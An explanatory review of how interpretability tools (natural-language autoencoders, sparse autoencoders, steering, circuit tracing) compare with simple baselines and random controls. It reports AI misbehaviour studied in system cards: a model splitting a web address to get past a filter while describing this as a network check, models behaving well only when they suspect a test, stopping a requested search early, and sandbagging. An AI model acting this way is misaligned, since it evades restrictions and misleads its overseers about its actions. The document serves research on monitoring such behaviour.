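Vaguer clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to Claude's transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they added almost nothing to what Claude could already get from the transcript.

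### Guessing the cause without a tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to find possible explanations, which researchers then check by other means. They describe several cases where the NLAs' descriptions pointed to a cause.

In an appendix, *Would this change your answer?* tests whether anyone needed the tool to think of those causes. The researchers described four of the behaviours to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without giving the causes, and asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it. The table shows how many times out of ten the published cause came first and how many times it was in the top three.

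| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first, top three | Opus 4.5: first, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | Training data with translated prompts but untranslated answers | 9, 10 | 3, 6 |
| Ignoring a calculator's wrong result and giving the right one | The model had already worked out the answer itself | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model chose a rhyme before writing the line | 2, 8 | 7, 10 |
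| Repeating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted | The model had memorised the wrong answer in training | 10, 10 | 6, 10 |

The guesses are impressive, but the test is small and has weaknesses. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and a clear description of a behaviour can contain much of its explanation. Earlier research had reported that a Claude model plans its rhymes, which the guessers may have learned from their training data. For the repeated wrong answers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they had suspected memorisation before they used the NLA. This supports the view that the NLA wasn't needed to suggest that cause, but it also makes the case a poor test of discovery.

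Guessing a cause is also easier once someone has noticed the behaviour. The test can't show whether a tool would help someone find unusual behaviour among thousands of transcripts, though the paper accepts that tools might.

In the two experiments, the tools added little when the behaviour was already known. A language model can often include the right cause in a short list without them, and in the main experiment they didn't help Claude judge which causes were right. None of the four cases began with an SAE, so the guessing test is only indirect evidence about SAEs.

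### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

A description of an activation can be accurate and still give an investigator no new information, if it only repeats what the model was reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two older methods for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* "Privileged" here means that someone can get the information from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. LIT trains a language model much as an activation oracle is trained, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that has had no such training.

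One evaluation tested LIT and Patchscopes on questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate these methods, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was the same model, given the original text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method has revealed anything about a model's internals.

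Li and colleagues then tested the two methods on facts that only the model under study had learned. They trained it on biographies of invented people, with details such as where each came from and what they liked to eat, and used both methods to read those facts from its activations. When the facts fitted the names, for example when people came from countries where their names were typical, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both the people and the possible answers were made up, neither method got anything right.

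They also tried the reverse, giving the facts to the model that writes the descriptions but not to the model under study. The methods then answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, although the activations came from a model that had never learned the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

The experiments didn't include NLAs, which may do better. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The NLA descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. The word wasn't written in the text, although a good reader might have guessed it from the hints.

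#### How much depends on the reader

An explanation may tell one reader something that another could have worked out from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

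CHIVE had some of the strongest available models read transcripts from much weaker ones. A company auditing its best model has no stronger reader, so a tool might add more there than it did in CHIVE. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a weaker investigator and checking whether the tools begin to help.

Bazzani and Mossing also found reason to doubt that better NLAs would solve the problem. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A language model then tried to tell from the NLA's description whether the square had influenced Qwen. Their improved NLAs did better on most other tests but not on this one, and longer training didn't help much. They suggest that activations may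 contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

### Cases where nobody can edit the prompt

The CHIVE paper describes its test as a proxy for cases where no one can check the answer by experiment. Marks discussed such cases in a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the paper's announcement. Marks thought CHIVE was a fair test and became less confident in the tools because of it, but had never expected them to help most with this kind of task.

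Marks gives the example of a model that avoids harming someone because it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The obvious way to check would be to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but a convincing opportunity to kill someone is very hard to stage. Another example is a model that deliberately gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. In both cases, the model may represent something that its inputs and outputs don't reveal.

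These are good reasons to keep testing the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in such cases. The tools' task in CHIVE was easier in one respect, because each true claim had a definite cause in the prompt. But many of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, and a commenter suggested that some of these might come from patterns in the training data and involve little processing that a tool could detect. More deliberate behaviour might leave clearer signs.

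Investigators also use these tools to find out what a model believed, which is different from predicting what it would have done. In a post about *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers point out that a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what it would have done. For example, if a tool suggests that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction, this is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction without that belief. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive and checking them, where possible, by changing the prompt or the activations.

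CHIVE didn't allow the tools to edit the prompt or change the activations. A tool that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and one that could change the activations would nearly do the same. The restriction makes sense for the test, but it rules out steering, one of the main ways of using an SAE to study causes.

The test also left out methods that trace how one part of a computation affects another. One such method, the attribution graph, estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check their explanation of the calculator case, and found that the result Claude had worked out itself, 491, influenced its answer more than the calculator's 492 did. Attribution graphs give direct evidence about causes, which a list of active latents does not. Rerunning CHIVE with these graphs available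 to the investigator would better test what SAEs can add to the transcript.

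## Comparisons with random directions and untrained networks

SAEs may have helped so little in CHIVE because many of their latents reflect the text or the SAE design more than they reflect the model. Researchers can check for this with a random control, which replaces the learned part with something random. If the results barely change, the learning contributed little.

A method can pass this test and still be worse than a prompt, which easily beat SAE steering in *AXBENCH*.

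### Two earlier controls

In 2018, Adebayo and co-workers tested saliency maps by randomising an image classifier's weights layer by layer, from the output backwards. They also trained a classifier on pictures with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change in both tests. Some popular techniques, such as guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same maps as before. Others, including the plain gradient, passed.

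Hewitt and Liang built a similar check for probes in 2019. A probe that names each word's part of speech may be reading it from the activations, or it may have learned the answers from its labelled examples. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No language model represents such labels, so a high score would show only that the probe is good at memorising. They called the gap between the real and random scores selectivity. If a probe got 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity would be only 5 points. Probes made from small neural networks tended to do well on both tasks, while linear probes were more selective.

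*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which the standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper warns that saliency methods, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends that researchers test each finding against an explicit alternative explanation.

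### SAEs trained on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, whose result agarriga blamed mainly on automatic labelling. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on activations from each original model and from several versions of it with random weights. As a stricter control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if that token had appeared before.

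A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE. To score each label, a language model received passages with some tokens marked and predicted, using only the label, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. Labels for the randomised models often scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, while labels for the stricter control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider among the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

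The stricter control suggests that label scores were similar because a network with random weights still starts from a consistent vector for each token. An SAE can therefore learn one latent for "Monday" and another for "the", and both are easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in the randomised models. The SAEs had therefore learned different things from the two kinds of model, and the label scores mostly did not reflect this difference.

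A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Marks and other researchers accepted the result but thought the labelling procedure explained part of it. Their explanation seems right, and it makes the result a stronger criticism of the scores than of SAEs.

How much this matters depends on the new use. Someone looking for patterns in restaurant reviews may not care whether a latent reflects the model or only the text, but an auditor must, because a latent that any network would produce from the same text is not evidence about what the audited model does with it.

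### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises part of the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, and their sparsity matched that of the data.

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other designs found 3 of the 3,200.

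This test is harsh in one respect, because two random directions typically overlap about five times as much in 100 dimensions as in the 2,304 of Gemma 2 2B. But TopK scored almost perfectly, so the easier version could be solved. The other designs failed it even though they reconstructed the activations fairly well.

#### The three baselines

On real activations nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers trained SAEs with parts that could learn little or nothing:

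- **Frozen decoder:** each latent's direction is random and never changes. Only the encoder and offsets learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random and may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that each latent responds to is random and fixed. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

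The table gives average scores over three runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the editing test, researchers copy latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". This edit should change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
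|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Detecting a concept with five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

In a separate test of labels, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

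The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly matches them at detection but is far behind at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches them at editing but is behind at detection. The trained SAE comes out ahead in the paper's own significance tests, which cover several designs, layers and models, in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-latent detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

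The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds, because its latents can still learn a great deal. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r, and the model has a real concept in a direction f at right angles to r. The latent may move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r. Its similarity with f is now 0.6, about thirty times the typical overlap between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity with f of up to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

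The detection result is harder to dismiss. Guessing would score 0.5. The trained SAE beats that by 0.221 and the frozen decoder by 0.192, or 87% as much. A search over tens of thousands of latents will usually find one that tracks a concept fairly well, even if their directions are untrained. The gap of 0.029 is also hard to measure, since Chanin's audit of the same benchmark found that two single runs of one-latent detection have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. On a later layer, though, the trained SAEs led by 0.05 to 0.08.

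The paper seems to have no published rebuttal, and Chanin describes the audit as complementary to it. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. The same precaution would suit a repurposing claim that rests on finding a latent for some concept. If a search through a frozen SAE finds a latent that works nearly as well, the original latent is weak evidence of what the trained SAE learned.

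### Latents that respond to surface words

A latent from a fully trained SAE can also track something simpler than its label suggests. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions often contain words like "wait" and "therefore", and a latent that tracks only those words would separate the two kinds of text just as well.

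Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose an activation contains a cue of strength 3 in a single direction, and reasoning that also has strength 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, because people can phrase the same argument in many ways. The reasoning's strength in each direction is only 0.3. With the standard sparsity penalty and λ = 1, the best code shrinks every entry by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue's strength falls to 2.5, and all of the reasoning disappears. This happens even if the dictionary contains every direction needed.

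They tested for the problem in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text and found the tokens that activated each latent most. They then inserted a few of these tokens, or short phrases, into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became noticeably more active. The 45% figure, from layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, includes weak effects, and only 23 of the 100 latents there showed a large effect.

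The researchers gave the remaining latents a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and reworded real reasoning so that it should not activate the latent. None of the 248 latents tested this way met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning latent.

That standard is strict, and the search was adversarial, with up to ten rounds of attempts per latent, so many useful latents might fail. Running the same search on latents for something uncontroversial, such as Arabic script, would show how many pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many latents, which their test of single latents can't rule out. Still, the token test is quick and would be a sensible first step for anyone who finds a latent labelled "deception".

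Their small steering experiment shows why steering needs its own control. They amplified each of the top three latents in Gemma 3 12B and gave the model two sets of hard questions. On GPQA, a four-option science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering had probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all. Without a comparison to random directions of the same strength, nobody can tell whether the drop was specific to these latents or whether any steering that strong would have caused it.

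### Controlling a steering experiment

The control repeats the experiment with random directions and keeps everything else the same, including the layer, the prompts and the length of the added vector. The layer matters because activations tend to grow as they pass through a model, so a vector of fixed length disturbs an early layer more than a late one.

A random vector used for comparison should be as long as the steering vector, because any vector changes a model's output if it is long enough. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a test on GPT-2 XL with a vector that runs from calm to anger. A random vector of the same length had no visible effect on the model's writing, but one ten times as long clearly changed it. The paper also reports that the random vector shifted next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. The total shift in probabilities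 is therefore a poor measure of success, and researchers have to measure the behaviour they meant to change.

A comparison needs more than one random direction, because random directions differ in their effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers by rotating activations within a plane. Random planes had little or no effect on five of six models but made the sixth behave erratically.

Suppose a learned direction raises the share of borderline requests a model refuses from 30% to 42%, a gain of 12 points. Twenty random directions of the same length, at the same layer, raise it by between 0 and 10 points, with an average of 4. A researcher who tried only one random direction could have credited the learning with anywhere from 2 to 12 points, depending on which one they drew. With all twenty, the best estimate of what the learning contributed is 12 − 4 = 8 points.

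The learned direction also beat all 20 random ones. If it were no better than random, it would come first out of 21 about 4.8% of the time (1/21), so this is moderately good evidence. The evidence is much weaker if the researcher tried ten learned directions and reported the best, because if all ten were no better than random, one of them would still score highest out of 30 a third of the time. And if a one-sentence instruction raises refusals by 40 points, there is no reason to use the learned direction, even though it beat the random ones.

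The kind of randomness also matters. In the GPT-2 experiment, a vector made from random text disrupted the model's English, while a pure noise vector of about the same length had no visible effect. Random SAE latents are also a tougher control than noise because training has already fitted their directions to the model's activations.

A random control can also show whether a result depends on an SAE's encoder or its decoder. In one of Farrell and colleagues' unlearning tests, random directions worked as well as the latents' own, so the result depended on when the encoder triggered the intervention, not on the decoder's directions.

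### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against suspicion of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a controlled experiment of this kind. Claude often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well only because it had noticed. Researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to this suspicion. Ten came from SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". The researchers then steered Claude away from each vector in turn.

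In 100 scenarios that offered a chance to misbehave, unsteered Claude voiced suspicion more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering away from each of the 14 vectors made it voice suspicion significantly less often. Steering away from some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced the model's voiced suspicion less and produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic takes this as evidence against the explanation that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave.

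The highest score alone would be weak evidence, because with 14 chosen vectors and 10 random ones, a chosen vector would score highest 58% of the time by chance. Several of the chosen vectors led to misbehaviour and none of the random ones did, which is stronger evidence. If seven vectors led to misbehaviour, for example, all seven would be among the chosen 14 by chance only about 1% of the time.

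The control is a better comparison for the SAE latents than for the prompt vectors, because the researchers did not match the prompt vectors' lengths. They also tuned the steering strength by hand to get large effects without garbled text. The effect depended on the scenario, with misbehaviour rising to a few percent in a test about sabotaging research and staying at zero in one about financial crime. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest of the chosen vectors again had significantly larger effects than random latents.

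Comparison with random latents can't rule out every other explanation. A chosen vector might represent both suspicion of tests and good behaviour, so steering away from it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the latents' labels refer to good or bad behaviour, but it can't exclude the possibility. The finding may also be specific to this model. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that similar steering made the later Claude Opus 4.5 voice less suspicion but had little effect on how often it misbehaved.

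The experiment is good evidence that these directions matter to Claude's behaviour, but it is no evidence that an SAE is needed to find such directions. Steering away from a vector made from one pair of prompts also led Claude to misbehave.

### Real effects that are harmful or too small

Beating a random control shows that an effect is specific to the chosen latents, but the effect may not be the one the researchers wanted. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, researchers tried to change when a model declines to answer. Switching off 200 chosen latents had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than switching off 200 random ones. They then had Claude check the model's answers and found that switching off the chosen latents made the model invent answers. On questions about well-known subjects, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

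An intended effect can also be too small to be useful. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an attempt to make a model show abilities it had been told to hide. Steering with latents related to deception and testing worked slightly better than steering with unrelated ones, though the results were mixed. It recovered some of the hidden ability, but existing methods recovered more.

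## Uses for which no comparison was published

Comparing a method with a baseline or a random control requires a task that can be scored. Some of the best-known successes in interpretability were presented as discoveries about a model, without such a task. A few have since been compared with a simple alternative, with mixed results.

### Tracing the steps to an answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. They trained a transcoder with 30 million latents to stand in for the parts of the model that process each token separately. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active latent contributes to other latents and to the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar latents by hand. The result is an attribution graph, in which anything the transcoder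 fails to reproduce appears as an error term that nobody can interpret.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

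These checks are good evidence that Claude uses an intermediate Texas step, though some of them were very unlikely to fail. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on latents before that layer match the graph by construction. Later latents and the final answer may not match it, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the answer.

However, the checks only compare Claude with and without altered latents, so they don't show whether someone could have learned about the Texas step with less work, for example by using a linear probe to read US states from raw activations. The paper's other famous finding is that Claude picks a rhyme before writing the line. In the guessing test, older models usually listed this finding among their first three guesses, perhaps because their training data included it.

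A fair comparison would also need new prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the examples they published are successes. Suppose an equally good method also worked on a quarter of prompts, but its successes were independent of circuit tracing's. It would succeed on about a quarter of the published examples, while circuit tracing would succeed on all of them.

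The researchers are cautious about using the method for safety audits. Their paper includes a model with a hidden objective, but they already knew what the objective was. They write that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

A brief search in December 2026 found no published comparison between attribution graphs and a language model's guesses about the same behaviour. It did find one between attribution graphs and circuits made from the model's own neurons, which need no transcoder or SAE.

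#### Circuits without a learned dictionary

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work had compared transcoders only with neurons whose weak activations were cut off. They compared ordinary neurons with SAE latents on a grammar task, in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". To score a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured

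faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing),

where "preference" is how strongly the model favours the right verb, and "nothing" means that every unit is set to its average. If the full model's preference is 5, the circuit's is 4.6 and the preference with nothing is 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, and neuron circuits were as small and faithful as SAE circuits. Earlier baselines had measured each block's output after the model had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits.

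Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama. Their program found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as in the original study, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states.

This suggests that a learned dictionary is often unnecessary for tracing circuits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the scored comparison covered only one narrow task and tested SAEs instead of the transcoder from the Claude study. But *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also found SAE latents no better than neurons at locating a chosen variable inside a model. Neither result shows whether anyone needs circuits.

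That would be easier to test on tasks with known answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses attribution graphs to predict whether a step of written reasoning is correct, and the obvious baseline is a language model that checks the same step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for written reasoning that doesn't match the model's computation, and a mismatch of that kind is harder to score than correctness.

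### Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often makes it worse at others. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to predict, before fine-tuning, on which subjects the model's performance will change most.

They first give the model questions from the training data, with and without two worked answers in the prompt, and pick the 100 latents that change most. The idea is that seeing worked answers affects a model somewhat as training on them would. For Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of these latents were also among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning. They then score each other subject by

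average over questions of Σ (activation with worked examples − activation without)²,

where the sum covers the 100 latents and the worked examples now come from that subject. A higher score predicts a larger change in performance.

A comparison has been published for this use, and the SAE beat the baselines. After the model was fine-tuned on maths problems, the SAE's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual changes in Qwen's performance, compared with 0.03 for the raw activations and 0.11 for the similarity between each subject and the training data. A third baseline, which compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, reached only 0.61, even though it needs the fine-tuned model.

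The 0.79 figure is probably too high for subjects in general, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 across all subjects. If picking the extremes doubles the variance of the changes, the correlation rises to about 0.63 with no improvement in the score. This selection wouldn't explain the method's lead over the baselines if they were all tested on the same subjects.

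The baselines don't include a language model's guess at which subjects would change most. Qwen lost most in engineering (9.8%), chemistry (6.4%) and physics (5.2%), and changed by less than 0.4% in law, history and psychology. A guess that the most mathematical subjects would change most would have been right about these six but wrong about maths, which changed less than business. It would take very little work to have a language model rank all the subjects and to score its ranking in the same way.

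Another option is to run the fine-tuning and test the result, which gives the exact answer. This may take little compute, since the maths dataset has only 817 examples. The SAE would save more when training takes a lot of compute, as reinforcement learning often does. But for reinforcement learning, the scores had only a low correlation with the actual changes, because the worked examples were poor at predicting which latents would change.

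### Reading gene networks from attention

Kendiukhov's study of models trained on biological data shows what can happen when researchers use a method before comparing it with baselines. Single-cell models are trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Their attention weights control how much they draw on one gene when processing another, and researchers had started to read these weights as a map of which genes regulate which. The papers that introduced two such models, scGPT and Geneformer, both presented this as a key application.

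*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested the idea on experiments that turned down one gene at a time. The task was to predict which other genes would change.

| What the prediction used | AUC, first cell type | AUC, second cell type |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
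| How much the other gene varies between cells | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The best predictor does not depend on which gene was turned down, presumably because a gene that varies a lot tends to change no matter what happens to the cell. Adding attention to a few simple statistics of this kind lowered the AUC by 0.0004. Switching off the 50 attention heads that best matched known gene regulation also made no significant difference, although switching off 20 random heads did.

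The choice of baseline matters a great deal here. In the second cell type, attention would have looked like a clear success if it had been compared only with correlation.

Kendiukhov found real biological structure in the attention weights, and notes that predicting an experiment's effects is different from identifying direct regulation. The weights may still interest biologists for other reasons. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies circuit tracing to this kind of model. The same gene statistics would be a good baseline for any claim that the resulting circuits predict what a gene does.

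### Reading what Claude Mythos 5 represents

An experiment eventually supplies the answer for genes, but no experiment so far can show directly what a language model believed. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports many readings of the model's internal state, mostly from a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words.

In one test, Mythos 5 was forbidden direct internet access. It split a web address into fragments to get past a filter, but in its written reasoning it presented this as checking whether the network was reachable. The NLA produced the description "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". This description is convincing, but the trick is visible in the command, so a careful reader of the transcript could have reported it too.

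In another case, someone asked the model to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it stopped after one search. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a token budget running out, although 2.43 million tokens remained. The model's text doesn't give this reason, so the NLA may have added information that the text lacks, or it may have invented the reason. The card provides no way to tell which.

Anthropic warns that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept. The selection of cases is another reason for caution, because a Claude investigator read transcripts already flagged as concerning and was told to look for places where the internal state didn't match the stated reasoning. A tool that makes things up would also produce such mismatches. Running the same investigation on ordinary transcripts would show how many mismatches it reports when nothing is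 wrong.

Anthropic did compare tools on some questions. One was how often, during training, the model represented that it was being graded. Linear probes gave broadly similar results to the NLA, but researchers couldn't measure this with SAEs. They suspected that their SAEs had no suitable latents, or that their way of interpreting latents was inadequate.

For evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, the card compares probes and the NLA with a black-box method, asking the model afterwards how likely it is that the conversation was a test. All three gave higher scores to tests than to real use, and higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. The NLA distinguished many test scenarios from real use where the probes could not. This doesn't show that the NLA is better at detecting evaluation awareness, because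 we know only which transcripts came from tests, not whether the model noticed. A tool could score well by describing odd details in the text that the model didn't take as signs of a test.

Steering helped less with Mythos 5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where random latents produced no misbehaviour. Suppressing one of three vectors related to evaluation awareness clearly increased misbehaviour in Mythos 5, but the controls, which came from pairs of unrelated sentences about things like trains, had effects of "comparable or smaller magnitude".

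### Why comparisons go missing

The system card's readings are hard to compare with a baseline because there is no known answer to check either against. Circuit tracing is hard to compare for a different reason. When it produces a discovery, a baseline has to make the same discovery without knowing it in advance, which is hard to arrange after publication because language models train on published papers. The baseline would have to be run before the tracing, on prompts that nobody has traced yet.

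People also disagree about which baseline to use. For the Dallas example it could be neurons, a probe or a language model's guess, and each tests a different claim. Researchers may be tempted to run no comparison, since critics are likely to ask for a different baseline whichever one they pick. Lindsey and colleagues have a more principled reason. They think a method is best judged by qualitative investigations, just as a microscope is best judged by discoveries. This is reasonable for a scientific instrument, but someone deciding whether to rely on the method in an audit still needs to know what it adds over the alternatives.

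### A test for readings of evaluation awareness

The missing test for evaluation awareness seems feasible. If a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, it should behave differently once the signs of a test are removed. The design below scores tools against measured changes in behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* did, but covers only evaluation awareness.

Researchers collect test transcripts in which the model says nothing about being tested. For each, they write an edit that removes one sign of a test, such as a placeholder company name or a suspiciously convenient password file. They run both versions 100 times and count how often a chosen behaviour occurs, such as reporting a problem to a human. They label the case "yes" if the rate changes by at least 30 percentage points and "no" if it changes by 10 or less, and drop anything in between. They continue until they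 have 200 cases of each kind, plus 50 for a pilot.

**Investigators.** The same language model predicts the answer for every case, using a new copy each time and the same token budget. It always has the original transcript, and what else it gets depends on the condition:

| Extra information | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what reading the transcript achieves |
| The model's own answer when asked if this was a test | The simplest black-box method |
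| Five guesses by another language model about what the model suspected | Shows whether any plausible suggestion would help as much |
| NLA descriptions from this transcript | The tool |
| NLA descriptions from a different transcript | A random control |

A language model rewrites the guesses and both sets of descriptions as five short statements in the same style, and the investigator isn't told where they came from. The people who write the edits never see the tool's output. The investigator gives a probability, and a program calculates the AUC against the measured answers, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right.

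The researchers use the pilot cases to find the strongest of the first three conditions, which becomes the baseline. Before the main run, they announce that the tool must beat it by at least 0.035 AUC. If AUCs are around 0.8 and the conditions produce fairly similar predictions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.017. A tool that adds nothing would then pass about 2% of the time, and one with a true advantage of 0.05 would pass about 80% of the time. The tool must also beat the descriptions from a different transcript by the same margin.

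The main run needs 80,000 responses from the model under study, plus those for discarded cases. A company that already runs audits on this scale can afford that.

An edit can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to suspicion. When Anthropic made some training prompts look more like real use, certain habits became less common, but the NLA's measure of grader awareness fell only modestly. The researchers should add cases where the edit changes something unrelated to testing. If the tool helps just as much on those, it is useful for predicting behaviour, but not because of its readings of suspicion.

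The test would also miss a model that suspects it is being tested and behaves well anyway. The tool might detect that suspicion correctly and still be marked wrong, because removing the sign of a test doesn't change the model's behaviour. This is acceptable if the aim is to learn whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Studying the model's beliefs for their own sake would require a different answer key, and nobody has proposed a convincing one.
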